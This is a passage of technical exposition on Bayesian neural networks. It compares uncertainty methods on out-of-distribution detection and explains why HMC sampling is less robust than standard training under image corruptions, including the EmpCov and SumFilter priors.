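Average accuracy across alterations can lead someone who cares about one particular alteration to choose the wrong method. Suppose network A classifies 90% of brightened images and 30% of noisy ones correctly, while network B classifies 60% of each correctly. Both average 60%, but A is the better choice for a camera that often faces the sun.

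## Tests on images from another dataset, such as SVHN

Testers check whether a network trained on CIFAR-10 gives higher uncertainty scores to SVHN images than to CIFAR-10 test images. They can't check its entropy against its error rate on SVHN, because none of the CIFAR-10 classes is correct for a house number.

### Preparing the images

Researchers usually pair MNIST with notMNIST or Fashion-MNIST, and CIFAR-10 with SVHN or CIFAR-100. They take the familiar images from the test set because a network is usually more confident on its training images, which would make detection look easier than it is. The test sets differ in size, so some researchers take equal samples. Raina and Schmah (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection from Small Training Sets using Bayesian Neural Network Classifiers*, drew 5,000 images from each dataset.

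The new images must also match the network's input size and colour channels. Fashion-MNIST and notMNIST share MNIST's 28 by 28 greyscale format, and SVHN and CIFAR-100 share CIFAR-10's 32 by 32 colour format. Larger photographs need resizing, which can leave them smoother or sharper than the training images. The network's predictions may then reflect the resizing rather than what the picture shows.

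Most networks receive normalised pixel values. The program subtracts the average pixel value of the training images and divides by their standard deviation. It should use the same two numbers for the new images. Suppose the training images have an average of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.25, while the house numbers have 0.4 and 0.2. A house-number pixel of 0.3 becomes −0.8 with the training statistics but −0.5 with the house numbers' own. Using each dataset's own statistics would give every dataset an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, erasing a real difference between them. It would also be impossible in practice, where the dataset each image belongs to is unknown.

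Not every unfamiliar image should have maximum predictive entropy. In a plain font, a capital I looks like a 1, so a confident prediction of "1" from an MNIST network is reasonable given its ten labels.

### The 2019 entropy histograms

Ovadia and colleagues tested their MNIST networks on notMNIST letters and their CIFAR-10 networks on SVHN house numbers, and plotted histograms of entropy and confidence for each method. On the letters, most methods had very low entropy and high confidence. Mean-field variational inference had higher entropy than the rest, but it also had the lowest accuracy on ordinary digits, so some of that entropy may have come from underfitting.

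Temperature scaling gave the highest entropy on SVHN's house-number images, but this is weak evidence that it separates SVHN from CIFAR-10, because it also raises the entropy of CIFAR-10 predictions. Deep ensembles also had high entropy on SVHN. Underfitting can't explain this, because they were the most accurate method on corrupted CIFAR-10 images.

The two methods that were Bayesian only in the last layer, one using variational inference and the other dropout, did worse than the standard network on SVHN. Ovadia and colleagues also tried a Gaussian process in that layer, which did no better. A likely reason is that the earlier layers have fixed weights. If those layers turn a house number into nearly the same features as a truck, every sampled last layer receives those features, and the samples will probably agree on "truck". Sampling the earlier layers too could give different features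 each time.

The problem seen with house numbers also occurs with text. Ovadia and colleagues trained classifiers on newsgroup posts, and the last-layer methods again did worse than the standard network. They gave wrong answers with higher confidence, especially on text from an unrelated collection.

### Hamiltonian Monte Carlo and specialised detectors

Izmailov and colleagues compared their HMC networks for CIFAR-10 with a deep ensemble and two methods designed to detect unfamiliar images. The table lists the AUROC for each.

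| Unfamiliar images | HMC | Deep ensemble | ODIN | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 88.1% | 85.3% | 96.7% | 99.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | 85.7% | 85.3% | 85.8% | 88.2% |

ODIN divides the logits by a large temperature and alters each image very slightly to raise the network's confidence, which tends to rise more for familiar images. The Mahalanobis method averages a network's internal features for each training class, then measures how far a new image's features lie from the nearest average, allowing for how the features normally vary together.

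HMC detected unfamiliar images better than the ensemble, by 2.9 percentage points on SVHN and 0.4 on CIFAR-100, even though it was less robust to corrupted images. But on SVHN, both specialised methods did far better than HMC while using only a single set of weights. More accurate Bayesian inference recovered only a little of the information about unfamiliarity that a standard network's features already contain.

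Izmailov and colleagues scored each image by HMC's confidence in its most likely class. Scoring by entropy might have given a somewhat different AUROC. Their table also has no result for a single standard network, so it doesn't show how much HMC gained over ordinary training.

Ovadia and colleagues left specialised detectors out of the 2019 benchmark because a fair comparison is difficult, partly because some of them require a known set of unfamiliar images. This can give them an advantage over a Bayesian network, which normally has no such examples to learn from.

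### Why SVHN is easy and CIFAR-100 is hard

The house numbers in SVHN differ from CIFAR-10 photographs in subject, layout and texture, so a detector can spot them without identifying what they show. CIFAR-100 photographs are much more similar to those in CIFAR-10. To reject a wolf, for example, a detector must distinguish it from the dogs in the training set. Izmailov and colleagues therefore call CIFAR-100 "near" the training data and SVHN "far" from it.

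In their results, however, SVHN was much easier than CIFAR-100 only for the specialised methods. The Mahalanobis method and ODIN each scored 10.9 points higher on SVHN, while HMC scored 2.4 points higher and the ensemble scored the same. The predicted probabilities depend on how an image compares with the ten classes. A house number can look very unlike a photograph of a truck and still resemble a truck more than it resembles a frog, so the network's confidence may stay high. The Mahalanobis method uses the features directly, so it can pick up the difference in style.

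SVHN is sometimes easier to detect than CIFAR-100 with probability-based scores. A standard 18-layer network trained by Raina and Schmah had an entropy-based AUROC of 90.8% on SVHN and 82.7% on CIFAR-100. A good SVHN score alone is therefore weak evidence of how a network will handle unfamiliar objects that resemble its training classes.

### Variational, Laplace and function-space methods

*Tractable Function-Space Variational Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks* (Rudner, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tests many of the methods that need less computation than HMC. It uses a four-layer network for Fashion-MNIST and an 18-layer network for CIFAR-10, and averages results over ten training runs.

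| Method | Fashion-MNIST accuracy | AUROC, MNIST | AUROC, notMNIST | CIFAR-10 accuracy | AUROC, SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard network | 91.7% | 87.0% | 74.9% | 93.2% | 94.7% |
| Mean-field variational inference | 91.0% | 93.1% | 88.9% | 90.0% | 92.1% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 90.6% | 88.5% | 80.0% | 93.6% | 92.4% |
| SWAG | 92.6% | 85.2% | 80.3% | 93.1% | 89.8% |
| Linearised Laplace | 92.3% | 95.6% | – | – | – |
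| Function-space, single-colour images | 93.1% | 96.2% | 95.0% | 93.4% | 94.8% |
| Function-space, real extra images | 93.5% | 99.8% | 97.3% | 93.6% | 98.1% |
| Deep ensemble | 92.5% | 89.2% | 83.2% | 95.1% | 98.0% |

On Fashion-MNIST, variational inference beat the standard network by 6 points at detecting digits and by 14 at detecting letters. Its accuracy was less than a point lower, so underfitting is unlikely to explain such large gains. The linearised Laplace method of Immer and colleagues detected digits even better.

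On CIFAR-10, by contrast, variational inference, dropout and SWAG were all worse than the standard network at detecting house numbers, and variational inference was also three percentage points less accurate. Of the methods trained without extra images, only the ensemble was clearly better than the standard network. Osawa and colleagues had reported that their variational method, VOGN, improved uncertainty estimates on unfamiliar data, so the result probably also depends on how researchers train a variational network and which standard network they compare it with.

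The function-space method, like that of Cinquin and Bamler, works with a prior on the function the network computes. Rudner and colleagues choose a prior under which predictions are very uncertain on a set of "context" images, and train the network to stay close to it there. The training objective to maximise is

$$\mathbb{E}_{q}\big[\log p(\mathbf{y}\mid f(\mathbf{x},w))\big]-\max_{X}\,\text{KL}\big(\tilde q(f(X))\,\|\,\tilde p(f(X))\big).$$

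The first term rewards a good fit to the labels $\mathbf{y}$ of the training images $\mathbf{x}$. In the second term, each $X$ is a random set of context images. The distributions $\tilde q$ and $\tilde p$ approximate how the network's logits on those images are distributed under the trained weights and under the prior, respectively. Rudner and colleagues obtain them by linearising the network, as in linearised Laplace. Both distributions are then Gaussian, so the KL divergence between them has an exact formula. The program calculates it for several random sets and penalises the largest value. Predictions still use the original network.

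The method's lead over the standard network on SVHN depended heavily on the context images. It was only 0.1 points with single-colour images but 3.4 points with CIFAR-100, which also let a single function-space network match the ensemble. CIFAR-100 contains no house numbers, so the method wasn't trained on the test images, but the standard network and the ensemble weren't given comparable extra images. Using CIFAR-100 as context also makes it an unfair test of the finished network, because training has already pushed the network's predictions on those images towards uncertainty.

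### Uncertainty in the activations of a finished network

Many users start with a pretrained network. In *Activation-Space Uncertainty Quantification for Pretrained Networks*, Bergna, Depeweg and colleagues (2026) leave the network's weights unchanged and put the uncertainty in its activation functions, such as ReLU.

They run the training images through the network once and store the values that enter a chosen activation function. To save memory, they group these values and keep only the centre of each group. They then replace the activation function with a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions, whose average is exactly the original function. For a new image with values $z$, the variance of one unit's output is

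$$\sigma^2(z)=k(z,z)-\mathbf{k}(z)^{\top}\big(\mathbf{K}+s^2 I\big)^{-1}\mathbf{k}(z),$$

where $k$ measures similarity and falls with distance. The vector $\mathbf{k}(z)$ holds the similarities between $z$ and the 50 nearest stored centres, $\mathbf{K}$ holds those among the centres themselves, and $s^2$ is a small number that keeps the calculation stable.

With one stored centre and $s=0$, the formula gives a variance of $c^2(1-e^{-d^2/\ell^2})$ at distance $d$ from the centre, where $c^2$ is the maximum variance and $\ell$ is the distance scale. The variance is 0 at the centre, 63% of the maximum at a distance of $\ell$ and 98% at $2\ell$. To carry the variance through the remaining layers, the program multiplies it by the square of each weight and by the square of the slope at each later activation function. The average logits stay the same, so the network keeps its original accuracy.

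Bergna and colleagues compared this method with others on trained CIFAR-10 networks of 44 and 56 layers, using SVHN as the unfamiliar data.

| Method | AUROC, 44 layers | AUROC, 56 layers | Test time, 44 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard network | 88.5% | 92.4% | 0.8 s |
| Mean-field variational inference | 89.0% | 92.9% | 1.0 s |
| Linearised Laplace, Kronecker-factored | 85.5% | 91.7% | 3.6 s |
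| Linearised Laplace, last layer only | 89.5% | 93.4% | 1.0 s |
| VaLLA | 92.8% | 96.0% | 273 s |
| Gaussian process activations | 93.1% | 95.3% | 2.9 s |

VaLLA, a variational version of linearised Laplace, detected unfamiliar images about as well as the new method but took almost a hundred times as long. Its probabilities on ordinary CIFAR-10 images were better, with an NLL of 0.201 on the 44-layer network against 0.230 for Gaussian process activations and 0.275 for the standard network. Laplace with uncertainty in all layers did worse than the standard network, while the last-layer version did about one point better. This differs from the 2019 result for last-layer methods, but those methods trained the uncertain last layer with the rest of the network, whereas Laplace adds uncertainty after training.

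The methods ranked differently on smaller networks. Bergna and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers on Fashion-MNIST and tested it on MNIST digits. The AUROC from entropy was 84.6% for the standard network, 86.3% for an ensemble and 90.9% for Kronecker-factored Laplace. The more computationally demanding version of their own method reached 99.0%. When they trained on MNIST and tested on Fashion-MNIST, Laplace scored slightly higher than their method, at 97.1% against 96.9%. But Laplace also raised the ECE on ordinary digits from 0.005 to 0.042, so it had become too uncertain about familiar images.

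Gaussian process activations, like the Mahalanobis method, respond to how far an input is from the training data, as measured inside the network. This may explain why they detect SVHN images well without relying on disagreement among several sets of weights.

### Small training sets and mutual information

When training images are scarce, many settings of the weights fit them, so averaging over the posterior should matter more. Raina and Schmah tested this by training small networks on 500, 1,000 or 5,000 MNIST digits. They held out a fifth of each set for validation. The Bayesian version used variational inference and averaged 500 sampled networks.

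With 5,000 digits, entropy separated MNIST from Fashion-MNIST with an AUROC of 79.3% for the standard network and 94.2% for the Bayesian one. For notMNIST the scores were 82.5% and 93.2%. With 500 digits, the standard network's AUROC on Fashion-MNIST was 52.4%, barely better than chance, while the Bayesian network reached 83.1%.

Some of this gain probably comes from the Bayesian network learning better in general. After training on 500 digits, it classified 92.6% of the test digits correctly, compared with 84.2% for the standard network. The standard network also had no prior on its weights, so the comparison combines the effect of a prior with that of averaging. Its AUROC on Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters from 50 alphabets, was erratic, at 14.5%, 85.8% and 71.7% as the training set grew. An AUROC of 14.5% means the network was usually less certain about digits than about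 unfamiliar characters.

For CIFAR-10, Raina and Schmah used 5,000 images and an 18-layer network pretrained on ImageNet. The standard network continued training from the pretrained weights, and the Bayesian network used them to set its prior. The Bayesian network was slightly more accurate, at 88.0% against 86.1%. Places365 contains photographs of scenes, and Textures contains close-ups of surfaces and patterns.

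| Unfamiliar images | Standard network, entropy | Bayesian network, entropy | Bayesian network, mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 90.8% | 91.1% | 79.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 82.7% | 83.4% | 78.4% |
| Places365 | 92.5% | 93.4% | 60.8% |
| Textures | 95.9% | 96.9% | 56.4% |

The Bayesian network's entropy was better than the standard network's at detecting unfamiliar images, by about a point or less. Its mutual information, the part of the entropy that measures disagreement between sampled networks, was much worse. This counts against the usual Bayesian argument that disagreement should be the best sign of an unfamiliar image.

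A threshold on mutual information that caught 95% of the Textures images also wrongly flagged 55% of the CIFAR-10 images. Together with the AUROC, this means that a randomly chosen texture has higher mutual information than a randomly chosen flagged CIFAR-10 image at most a quarter of the time. The sampled networks therefore disagreed most about a large group of familiar photographs.

Raina and Schmah attribute the problem to the prior. They used a mixture of two Gaussians as the prior for each weight on MNIST, where mutual information did about as well as entropy, but a single Gaussian on CIFAR-10. They may be right, but the two experiments also differ in architecture, images and pretraining. Pretraining could matter because the sampled networks may all stay close to the ImageNet weights and so share the same features and mistakes.

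Mutual information is sometimes the better score. In Bergna and colleagues' test of Fashion-MNIST networks on MNIST digits, it raised the AUROC from 86.3% to 93.8% for the ensemble and from 90.9% to 97.0% for Kronecker-factored Laplace, but lowered it from 85.0% to 71.6% for last-layer Laplace.

On CIFAR-10, Raina and Schmah got better results than with either score by averaging the logits over the sampled networks and using the largest average as a measure of familiarity. This gave 93.0% on SVHN and 84.8% on CIFAR-100, compared with 91.4% and 82.8% for the largest logit of the standard network. Adding the same number to every logit leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged, so softmax discards the overall level of the logits. That level seems to carry some information about whether an image is familiar.

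### Architecture and training loss

A change to a standard network can shift its SVHN score as much as a Bayesian method does. In *Neighborhood Smoothing for Calibration*, Horowitz and Gal (2026) trained CIFAR-10 networks with eight losses and two architectures, the 50-layer ResNet-50 and the much wider, 28-layer WideResNet-28-10. They measured how well confidence separated CIFAR-10 from SVHN. Every network used a single set of weights.

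| Training loss | ResNet-50 | WideResNet-28-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 93.6% | 90.0% |
| Focal loss | 90.0% | 87.2% |
| Label smoothing | 85.9% | 92.1% |
| Margin-based label smoothing | 90.6% | 94.0% |
| MMCE | 94.6% | 97.6% |
| MDCA | 92.7% | 91.5% |
| s-AvUC | 93.4% | 91.9% |
| NeSCal | 92.8% | 87.7% |

The usual loss is cross-entropy, which is the average NLL on the training images. Focal loss gives less weight to images that the network already classifies confidently. Label smoothing trains the network towards a probability slightly below 100% for the correct class, and margin-based label smoothing does something similar through the gaps between logits. MMCE, MDCA and s-AvUC each add a different penalty for poor calibration. Horowitz and Gal introduce NeSCal, which penalises different predictions for images with similar internal features.

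The scores span 8.7 points for ResNet-50 and 10.5 for WideResNet. By comparison, the ensemble scored 3.4 points higher than a standard network in Rudner and colleagues' experiment, and the best method in Bergna and colleagues' experiment gained 4.6 points on the smaller network and 3.6 on the larger. Changing the architecture made about as much difference. The standard network scored 3.9 points higher with 56 layers than with 44, and with cross-entropy it scored 3.6 points lower for WideResNet than for ResNet-50.

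The best loss also depended on the architecture. Label smoothing was 7.6 points worse than cross-entropy on ResNet-50 but 2.1 points better on WideResNet. Only MMCE beat cross-entropy by at least a point on both.

Better probabilities on ordinary images did not reliably lead to better detection. NeSCal reduced the NLL on CIFAR-10 from 0.207 to 0.184 for ResNet-50 and from 0.197 to 0.175 for WideResNet, but lowered the SVHN score for both networks. On ResNet-50, focal loss and MMCE had almost the same calibration error on CIFAR-10 (about 0.009 and 0.008, measured with bins of equal size), yet their SVHN scores were 4.7 points apart.

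These differences make scores from separate papers hard to compare. HMC scored 88.1%, lower than every standard network with ordinary training in the later experiments. Those networks scored from 88.5%, for Bergna and colleagues' 44-layer network, to 94.7%, for Rudner and colleagues' 18-layer one. This doesn't mean ordinary training beats HMC, because Izmailov and colleagues used a 20-layer network, trained it on 40,960 images and left out data augmentation, all of which could lower the score.

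Chance also affects the results. Rudner and colleagues report a standard error of 0.27 points for the standard network's SVHN score over ten runs, which implies that individual runs typically differ from the average by about 0.9 points. The ensemble's lead of 3.4 points is much larger than that, but a lead of 0.1 points, like that of the function-space method with single-colour images, could easily be due to chance. Horowitz and Gal give no error estimates for their SVHN scores, so differences of a point or two between their losses may also be due to chance.

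## Why accurate Bayesian inference can be less robust than standard training

HMC networks separated SVHN house numbers from CIFAR-10 images slightly better than a deep ensemble did. But they did worse than the ensemble on corrupted CIFAR-10 images, and worse than a single standard network when the corruption was strong. Izmailov and colleagues called this surprising, because approximate Bayesian methods such as dropout had beaten standard training on such images in the benchmark of Ovadia and colleagues. Since HMC comes much closer to the exact posterior than dropout does, Izmailov and colleagues suggest that the gains of the approximate methods may be a sign of poor approximation.

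### HMC on corrupted photographs

The large HMC experiment tested a 20-layer network on 16 types of corruption at five strengths. On clean test images, HMC's accuracy was more than five percentage points higher than the standard network's. On corrupted images, HMC did worse than all four other methods: the standard network, an ensemble of 50 networks, mean-field variational inference and SGLD. SGLD is a cruder sampler than HMC, but it was the most robust method on average. Pixelation, which merges small blocks of pixels into single colours, produced one of the widest gaps. People can still easily recognise images pixelated at the strongest setting, but HMC classified 44% of them correctly, compared with 69% for the standard network.

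The accuracy gap between HMC and a single standard network may be smaller than reported. In *Robustness to Corruption in Pre-trained Bayesian Neural Networks*, Wang and Aitchison (2022) trained five standard networks with the same code and got a lower average accuracy than the published figure, which they think came from a single run. They confirmed, however, that HMC was less accurate than the ensemble at every corruption strength.

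A second paper, by Izmailov and colleagues, tested smaller networks, which take only hours to sample. On CIFAR-10, it compared HMC with a standard network and an ensemble of ten, all using a small convolutional architecture. HMC was again the most accurate on clean images, but it was less accurate than the single standard network on most types of corruption, including all four kinds of noise.

HMC's probabilities held up better than its accuracy. On average over the corruptions, its log-likelihood and ECE were better than the standard network's, but under heavy corruption they were much worse than the ensemble's. For impulse noise and pixelation at the highest strength, HMC did worse than the standard network on both scores. On STL-10, whose photographs come from a different source, HMC was more accurate than the standard network but much less accurate than the ensemble.

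### MNIST, one alteration at a time

On MNIST-C, convolutional HMC networks were most competitive when the digits were rotated, moved, resized or sheared. Under the brightness and fog alterations, HMC with a Laplace prior, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails than a bell curve, was no more accurate than random guessing, while the ensemble stayed above 90% accuracy. On SVHN digits, the convolutional HMC networks were nearly 20 percentage points less accurate than both the standard network and the ensemble.

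Fully connected networks did about equally well on SVHN with every method, but their results on the corrupted digits differed by method. The table gives the accuracy of a network with two hidden layers of 256 neurons.

| Test images | Standard network | Mean-field variational inference | HMC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered MNIST | 98.5% | 97.9% | 98.2% |
| Gaussian noise | 70.6% | 62.5% | 43.2% |
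| Motion blur | 86.7% | 82.2% | 82.1% |
| Scaling | 77.6% | 70.5% | 69.5% |
| Brightness | 50.6% | 68.9% | 22.3% |
| Stripe | 34.1% | 47.7% | 34.8% |
| Canny edges | 68.0% | 70.0% | 63.3% |

(The paper labels the first row "CIFAR-10", but the network and the accuracies fit ordinary MNIST.)

HMC was only 0.3 points behind the standard network on unaltered digits but 27 points behind under Gaussian noise. Drawing more samples would not have closed the gap. Increasing the number of samples from 100 to 1,200 raised HMC's accuracy from 22.3% to 23.4% under the brightness change and from 34.8% to 38.0% on striped digits.

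### Pixels that are always black

The explanation that Izmailov and colleagues give starts with the corners of MNIST images, where the pixels are black, with a value of 0, in every training image. Let $w$ be the weight that links one such pixel to a neuron in the first hidden layer, and let $W'$ be all the other weights. The network multiplies $w$ by 0 on every training image, so $w$ has no effect on any training prediction and drops out of the likelihood. If the prior treats $w$ as independent of the other weights, the posterior splits into two factors:

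$$p(w,W'\mid\mathcal{D})=p(w)\cdot\frac{p(\mathcal{D}\mid W')\,p(W')}{p(\mathcal{D})}.$$

The posterior for $w$ is therefore the same as its prior, however many training images there are. Each network that HMC samples has a value of $w$ drawn at random from the prior.

Standard training sets $w$ to the value where the posterior is highest. The posterior depends on $w$ only through the factor $p(w)$, a bell curve centred on zero, so this value is $w=0$. During training, the images provide no gradient for this weight, and the penalty on large weights shrinks it a little toward zero at every step.

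The difference has no effect while the corner pixels stay black. But suppose that a neuron connects to 100 always-black pixels through independent weights $w$ with a standard deviation of 0.1, and that a corruption raises all 100 pixels to 0.5. Each pixel then adds $0.5w$ to the neuron's input, which has a standard deviation of 0.05. The variances add because the weights are independent, so the total has a variance of $100\times0.05^2=0.25$ and a standard deviation of 0.5. The same pixels add nothing in the standard network. Every neuron in the first layer of the sampled network receives its own random addition, so the later layers get inputs unlike any they had in training.

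Averaging over many sampled networks doesn't cancel these random additions. ReLU cuts off the negative ones, so they can't offset the positive ones. If the neuron's input would otherwise be 0, additions with a standard deviation of 0.5 raise its average output from 0 to $0.5/\sqrt{2\pi}\approx0.20$. In Bayesian linear regression the additions would cancel, so the average prediction would equal the standard model's and the disturbance would only make the prediction less certain.

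Izmailov and colleagues also consider making a single pixel extremely bright when it was black in every training image. They prove that, under mild conditions, the class a sampled network predicts then depends only on its weights, not on the digit shown. The proof resembles Hein and colleagues' argument about scaled-up images and has the same limitation, because real pixel values are capped.

Tests of standard training support the idea that robustness depends on the size of these weights. Networks trained without a weight penalty were about as robust as those trained with one, because the weights start small and training doesn't move those on black pixels away from zero. When Izmailov and colleagues started training from larger random weights, the networks became less robust to most corruptions.

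### Directions in which the training images do not vary

A programmer could delete pixels that are always black, but the same argument applies to any weighted sum of pixels that stays constant across the training images.

Suppose two neighbouring pixels always have the same value $x$ in the training images. A neuron receives $w_1x+w_2x=(w_1+w_2)x$ from them, so training constrains only the sum of the two weights, and the difference $w_1-w_2$ keeps its prior distribution. If noise then changes the pixels to $x+d$ and $x-d$, the neuron's input changes by $(w_1-w_2)d$, which is random in a sampled network. In a standard network, the penalty on large weights makes the two weights equal, because that is the smallest pair with a given sum, so the noise doesn't change the neuron's input.

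Suppose every training image satisfies $c_1x^1+\dots+c_mx^m=c_0$, where $x^1,\dots,x^m$ are its pixels and the $c$'s are fixed numbers, so that the training images lie on a flat surface in the space of all possible images. With an independent Gaussian prior on the first layer's weights and biases, the corresponding combination of weights and biases keeps its prior in the Bayesian network and is zero in the standard one. Any corruption that moves images off the surface therefore makes the Bayesian network's first-layer outputs depend on this random combination.

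Real images rarely satisfy such an equation exactly, so Izmailov and colleagues checked what happens when they almost do. They used principal component analysis, which ranks directions by how much the training images vary along them. Along the directions with the least variation, the HMC samples' weights had almost exactly the spread of the prior, while the standard network's were close to zero. Adding noise to the MNIST test images along only the 50 directions with the least variation barely affected the standard network but greatly reduced HMC's accuracy. Noise along the 50 directions with the most variation affected both about equally.

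By the same reasoning, accurate Bayesian inference should also perform poorly with very few training images, because a small set leaves many directions unconstrained. With 50 MNIST digits, HMC classified 53.4% of the test digits correctly and standard training 66.4%. With 100 digits the accuracies were 65.4% and 74.3%, and with 1,000 they were 90.3% and 90.2%. Raina and Schmah found that the Bayesian network did much better with 500 digits, but they used variational inference instead of HMC, and their standard network had no penalty on large weights.

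### Convolutional patches, noise and blur

A convolutional layer applies the same small filter to every patch of an image. A 5 by 5 filter has 25 weights for a grey image, and each of them multiplies bright pixels in some patches, so none always multiplies a black pixel. The argument therefore applies to patches instead of whole images. If some weighted sum of pixels is constant across all the training patches, the matching combination of filter weights keeps its prior. For example, pen strokes are fairly smooth, so patches of handwriting probably vary little along a fine checkerboard pattern.

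This explains why noise does so much more damage than moving the digit. Independent noise with variance $s^2$ on every pixel adds variance $s^2$ along every direction of unit length. That is a minor addition in directions where the training patches already vary a lot, but it makes up almost all of the variation in directions where they hardly vary, and the random weights pass it on to the rest of the network. Moving a digit leaves nearly all of its patches unchanged. Izmailov and colleagues confirmed that translation does not change the spread of MNIST patches along each principal component, while Gaussian noise increases the variance by a similar amount in all directions. Rotation, resizing and shearing mostly turn strokes into other plausible strokes, and the training set probably contains similar patches.

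Fully connected networks have less protection, because a resized digit can cover pixels that were black throughout training. This fits the table's eight-point gap between HMC and standard training on scaled digits.

The explanation works less well for blur. Izmailov and colleagues name noise and blur as the corruptions that hurt HMC most on CIFAR-10, but blurring makes neighbouring pixels more alike, so it should reduce variation along the neglected directions instead of adding to it. Pixelation is also an awkward case because it removes variation within each block of pixels, although it adds sharp edges between blocks.

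Some of the loss of robustness probably has another cause. In their paper on the large HMC experiment, Izmailov and colleagues point out that each HMC sample fits the training data less closely than a standard network does. Averaging hundreds of samples more than makes up for this on clean images, but not on noisy ones. When they added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 3 to MNIST digits, a standard network classified nearly 60% correctly and a single HMC sample only about 20%. Random weights along neglected directions would explain part of this weakness under noise, but the samples' poorer fit could also lower their accuracy on blurred images.

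### Why ensembles, dropout and SWAG largely escape

The members of a deep ensemble are standard networks, so they all have small weights along the neglected directions, and their average is as insensitive to those directions as each member is. Monte Carlo dropout also starts from one trained set of weights, and switching off units doesn't make the remaining weights on black pixels larger. SWAG fits its Gaussian to the weights that SGD passes through late in training, when the penalty has already brought the weights along neglected directions close to zero. SWAG therefore gives those weights very little variance.

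Variational inference avoids this problem only partly. If the approximating Gaussian could have any covariance matrix, its best fit would match the prior along any direction that the training images do not constrain, and the problem would remain in full. The mean-field version treats the weights as independent, which usually prevents this. In the earlier example of two pixels that are always equal, suppose that each weight has a prior standard deviation of 0.1, and that the training images fix the sum of the weights so precisely that, if we knew one weight, the other would have a standard deviation of only 0.01. In the exact posterior, $w_1-w_2$ has a standard deviation of 0.14. If the posterior is Gaussian, the best mean-field approximation gives each weight a standard deviation of 0.01, so $w_1-w_2$ has a standard deviation of only 0.014. Noise that makes the two pixels differ therefore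 disturbs the mean-field network a tenth as much as it disturbs a network that uses the exact posterior.

Mean-field inference has no such protection for an always-black pixel. The weight on that pixel is independent of the others in the exact posterior too, so the approximation reproduces the prior. The results in the table are consistent with this partial protection, since mean-field inference fell between HMC and standard training under Gaussian noise. But it also beat standard training on brightened, striped and edge-filtered digits, which does not follow from the argument about neglected directions.

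Sharma, Farquhar and colleagues (2022) argue in *Do Bayesian Neural Networks Need To Be Fully Stochastic?* that even methods that use impractical amounts of computation do not represent the posterior faithfully. If so, the HMC results don't show exactly how an ideal Bayesian network would behave. This objection does not apply to the black-pixel argument, which is a proof about the exact posterior and involves no sampler.

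Sharma and colleagues also question whether every weight needs a distribution. Across four kinds of inference and eight datasets, they found that giving every weight a distribution had no systematic benefit over doing so for only some weights and fixing the rest. Fixing the first layer at its trained values would remove the black-pixel problem in that layer. The problem could still occur deeper in the network, since a neuron that outputs zero for every training image acts as a black pixel for the next layer.

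### Priors that follow the training images

The harmful weights come straight from the prior, but changing the prior's shape or width is not enough to fix the problem. Izmailov and colleagues tried Gaussian, Laplace, Student-t and one other family of priors at several widths on MNIST. None matched standard training on all corruptions, and every family did badly under Gaussian noise, brightness and fog.

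They therefore designed a prior called EmpCov, short for empirical covariance, for the weights $w^1$ of the first layer:

$$p(w^1)=\mathcal{N}(0,\;\alpha\Sigma+\epsilon I),\qquad \Sigma=\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n}x_ix_i^{\top}.$$

The $x_i$ are the $n$ training images after subtracting their average, $\alpha$ sets the overall scale, and $\epsilon$ is a small positive number. Along a principal component of the images with variance $\sigma_i^2$, the prior variance of the weights is $\alpha\sigma_i^2+\epsilon$. The prior therefore allows large weights only where the images vary a lot, and keeps them close to zero where the images don't vary. If $\epsilon=0.0001$, the weights on the 100 black pixels in the earlier example have a standard deviation of 0.01 instead of 0.1, and the random addition to the neuron's input falls from 0.5 to 0.05. For a convolutional layer, $\Sigma$ is the covariance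 of the patches.

EmpCov uses the training images but not their labels, so it does not fit the prior to the labels as empirical Bayes does. It improved HMC on most corruptions for the fully connected MNIST network and the convolutional CIFAR-10 network, especially under noise and on SVHN and STL-10. With EmpCov, HMC was competitive with the ensemble, though it still did worse than a single standard network on CIFAR-10 images with altered contrast.

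On MNIST with a convolutional network, EmpCov raised HMC's accuracy from 32.7% to 58.3% under Gaussian noise and from 90.7% to 96.5% under impulse noise. It did little for brightness and fog, which change the average pixel value by 1.44 and 0.89 standard deviations. Adding a constant $c$ to every pixel changes a filter's output by the same amount everywhere, apart from the edges:

$$\text{conv}(w,\,x+c)=\text{conv}(w,x)+c\sum_{a,b}w_{a,b}.$$

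If the 25 weights of a filter are independent with a standard deviation of 0.1, their sum has a standard deviation of 0.5. Brightening the image by 1.44 then shifts the whole output by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.72. If the shift is strongly negative, the ReLU sets the entire output to zero, and the filter passes on no information about the digit.

For this problem, Izmailov and colleagues designed a second prior, SumFilter, which multiplies the usual Gaussian by a Laplace distribution that favours filters whose weights sum to nearly zero. Convolutional HMC networks with this prior did about as well as standard training, or better, on all the MNIST corruptions except impulse noise and edge detection. But unlike EmpCov, SumFilter didn't improve HMC's accuracy under Gaussian noise.

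Both priors depend on assumptions about which features matter. EmpCov works if the directions in which the inputs vary little are unimportant, which is plausible for photographs and handwriting. Izmailov and colleagues give the counterexample of digits written on many different wallpapers, where the wallpaper would vary more than the digits. EmpCov might then restrict the weights that recognise digits more than the ones that respond to the wallpaper.

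Another test of EmpCov used a version of MNIST in which ten extra pixels reveal the label during training but not at test time. These pixels vary a lot in the training images, so the prior allows large weights on them.

| Method | Fully connected network | Convolutional network |
|---|---|---|
| Standard network | 88.7% | 48.6% |
| Deep ensemble | 88.7% | 73.0% |
| HMC, Gaussian prior | 90.8% | 64.3% |
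| HMC, EmpCov prior | 87.0% | 64.4% |

EmpCov made no difference to the convolutional network and lowered the accuracy of the fully connected one. But with the ordinary Gaussian prior, HMC beat the standard network on both architectures. Accurate Bayesian inference is therefore less robust to some distribution shifts but not all, and the neglected directions matter only when the test images vary along them.

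### Cold posteriors

Lowering the posterior temperature also shrinks the harmful weights. If a weight has a Gaussian prior and no effect on the likelihood, a temperature of $T$ changes its standard deviation from $\alpha$ to $\alpha\sqrt{T}$. At $T=0.01$, the weights on the 100 black pixels shrink from 0.1 to 0.01, and the disturbance falls from 0.5 to 0.05, as it does with EmpCov in the example above.

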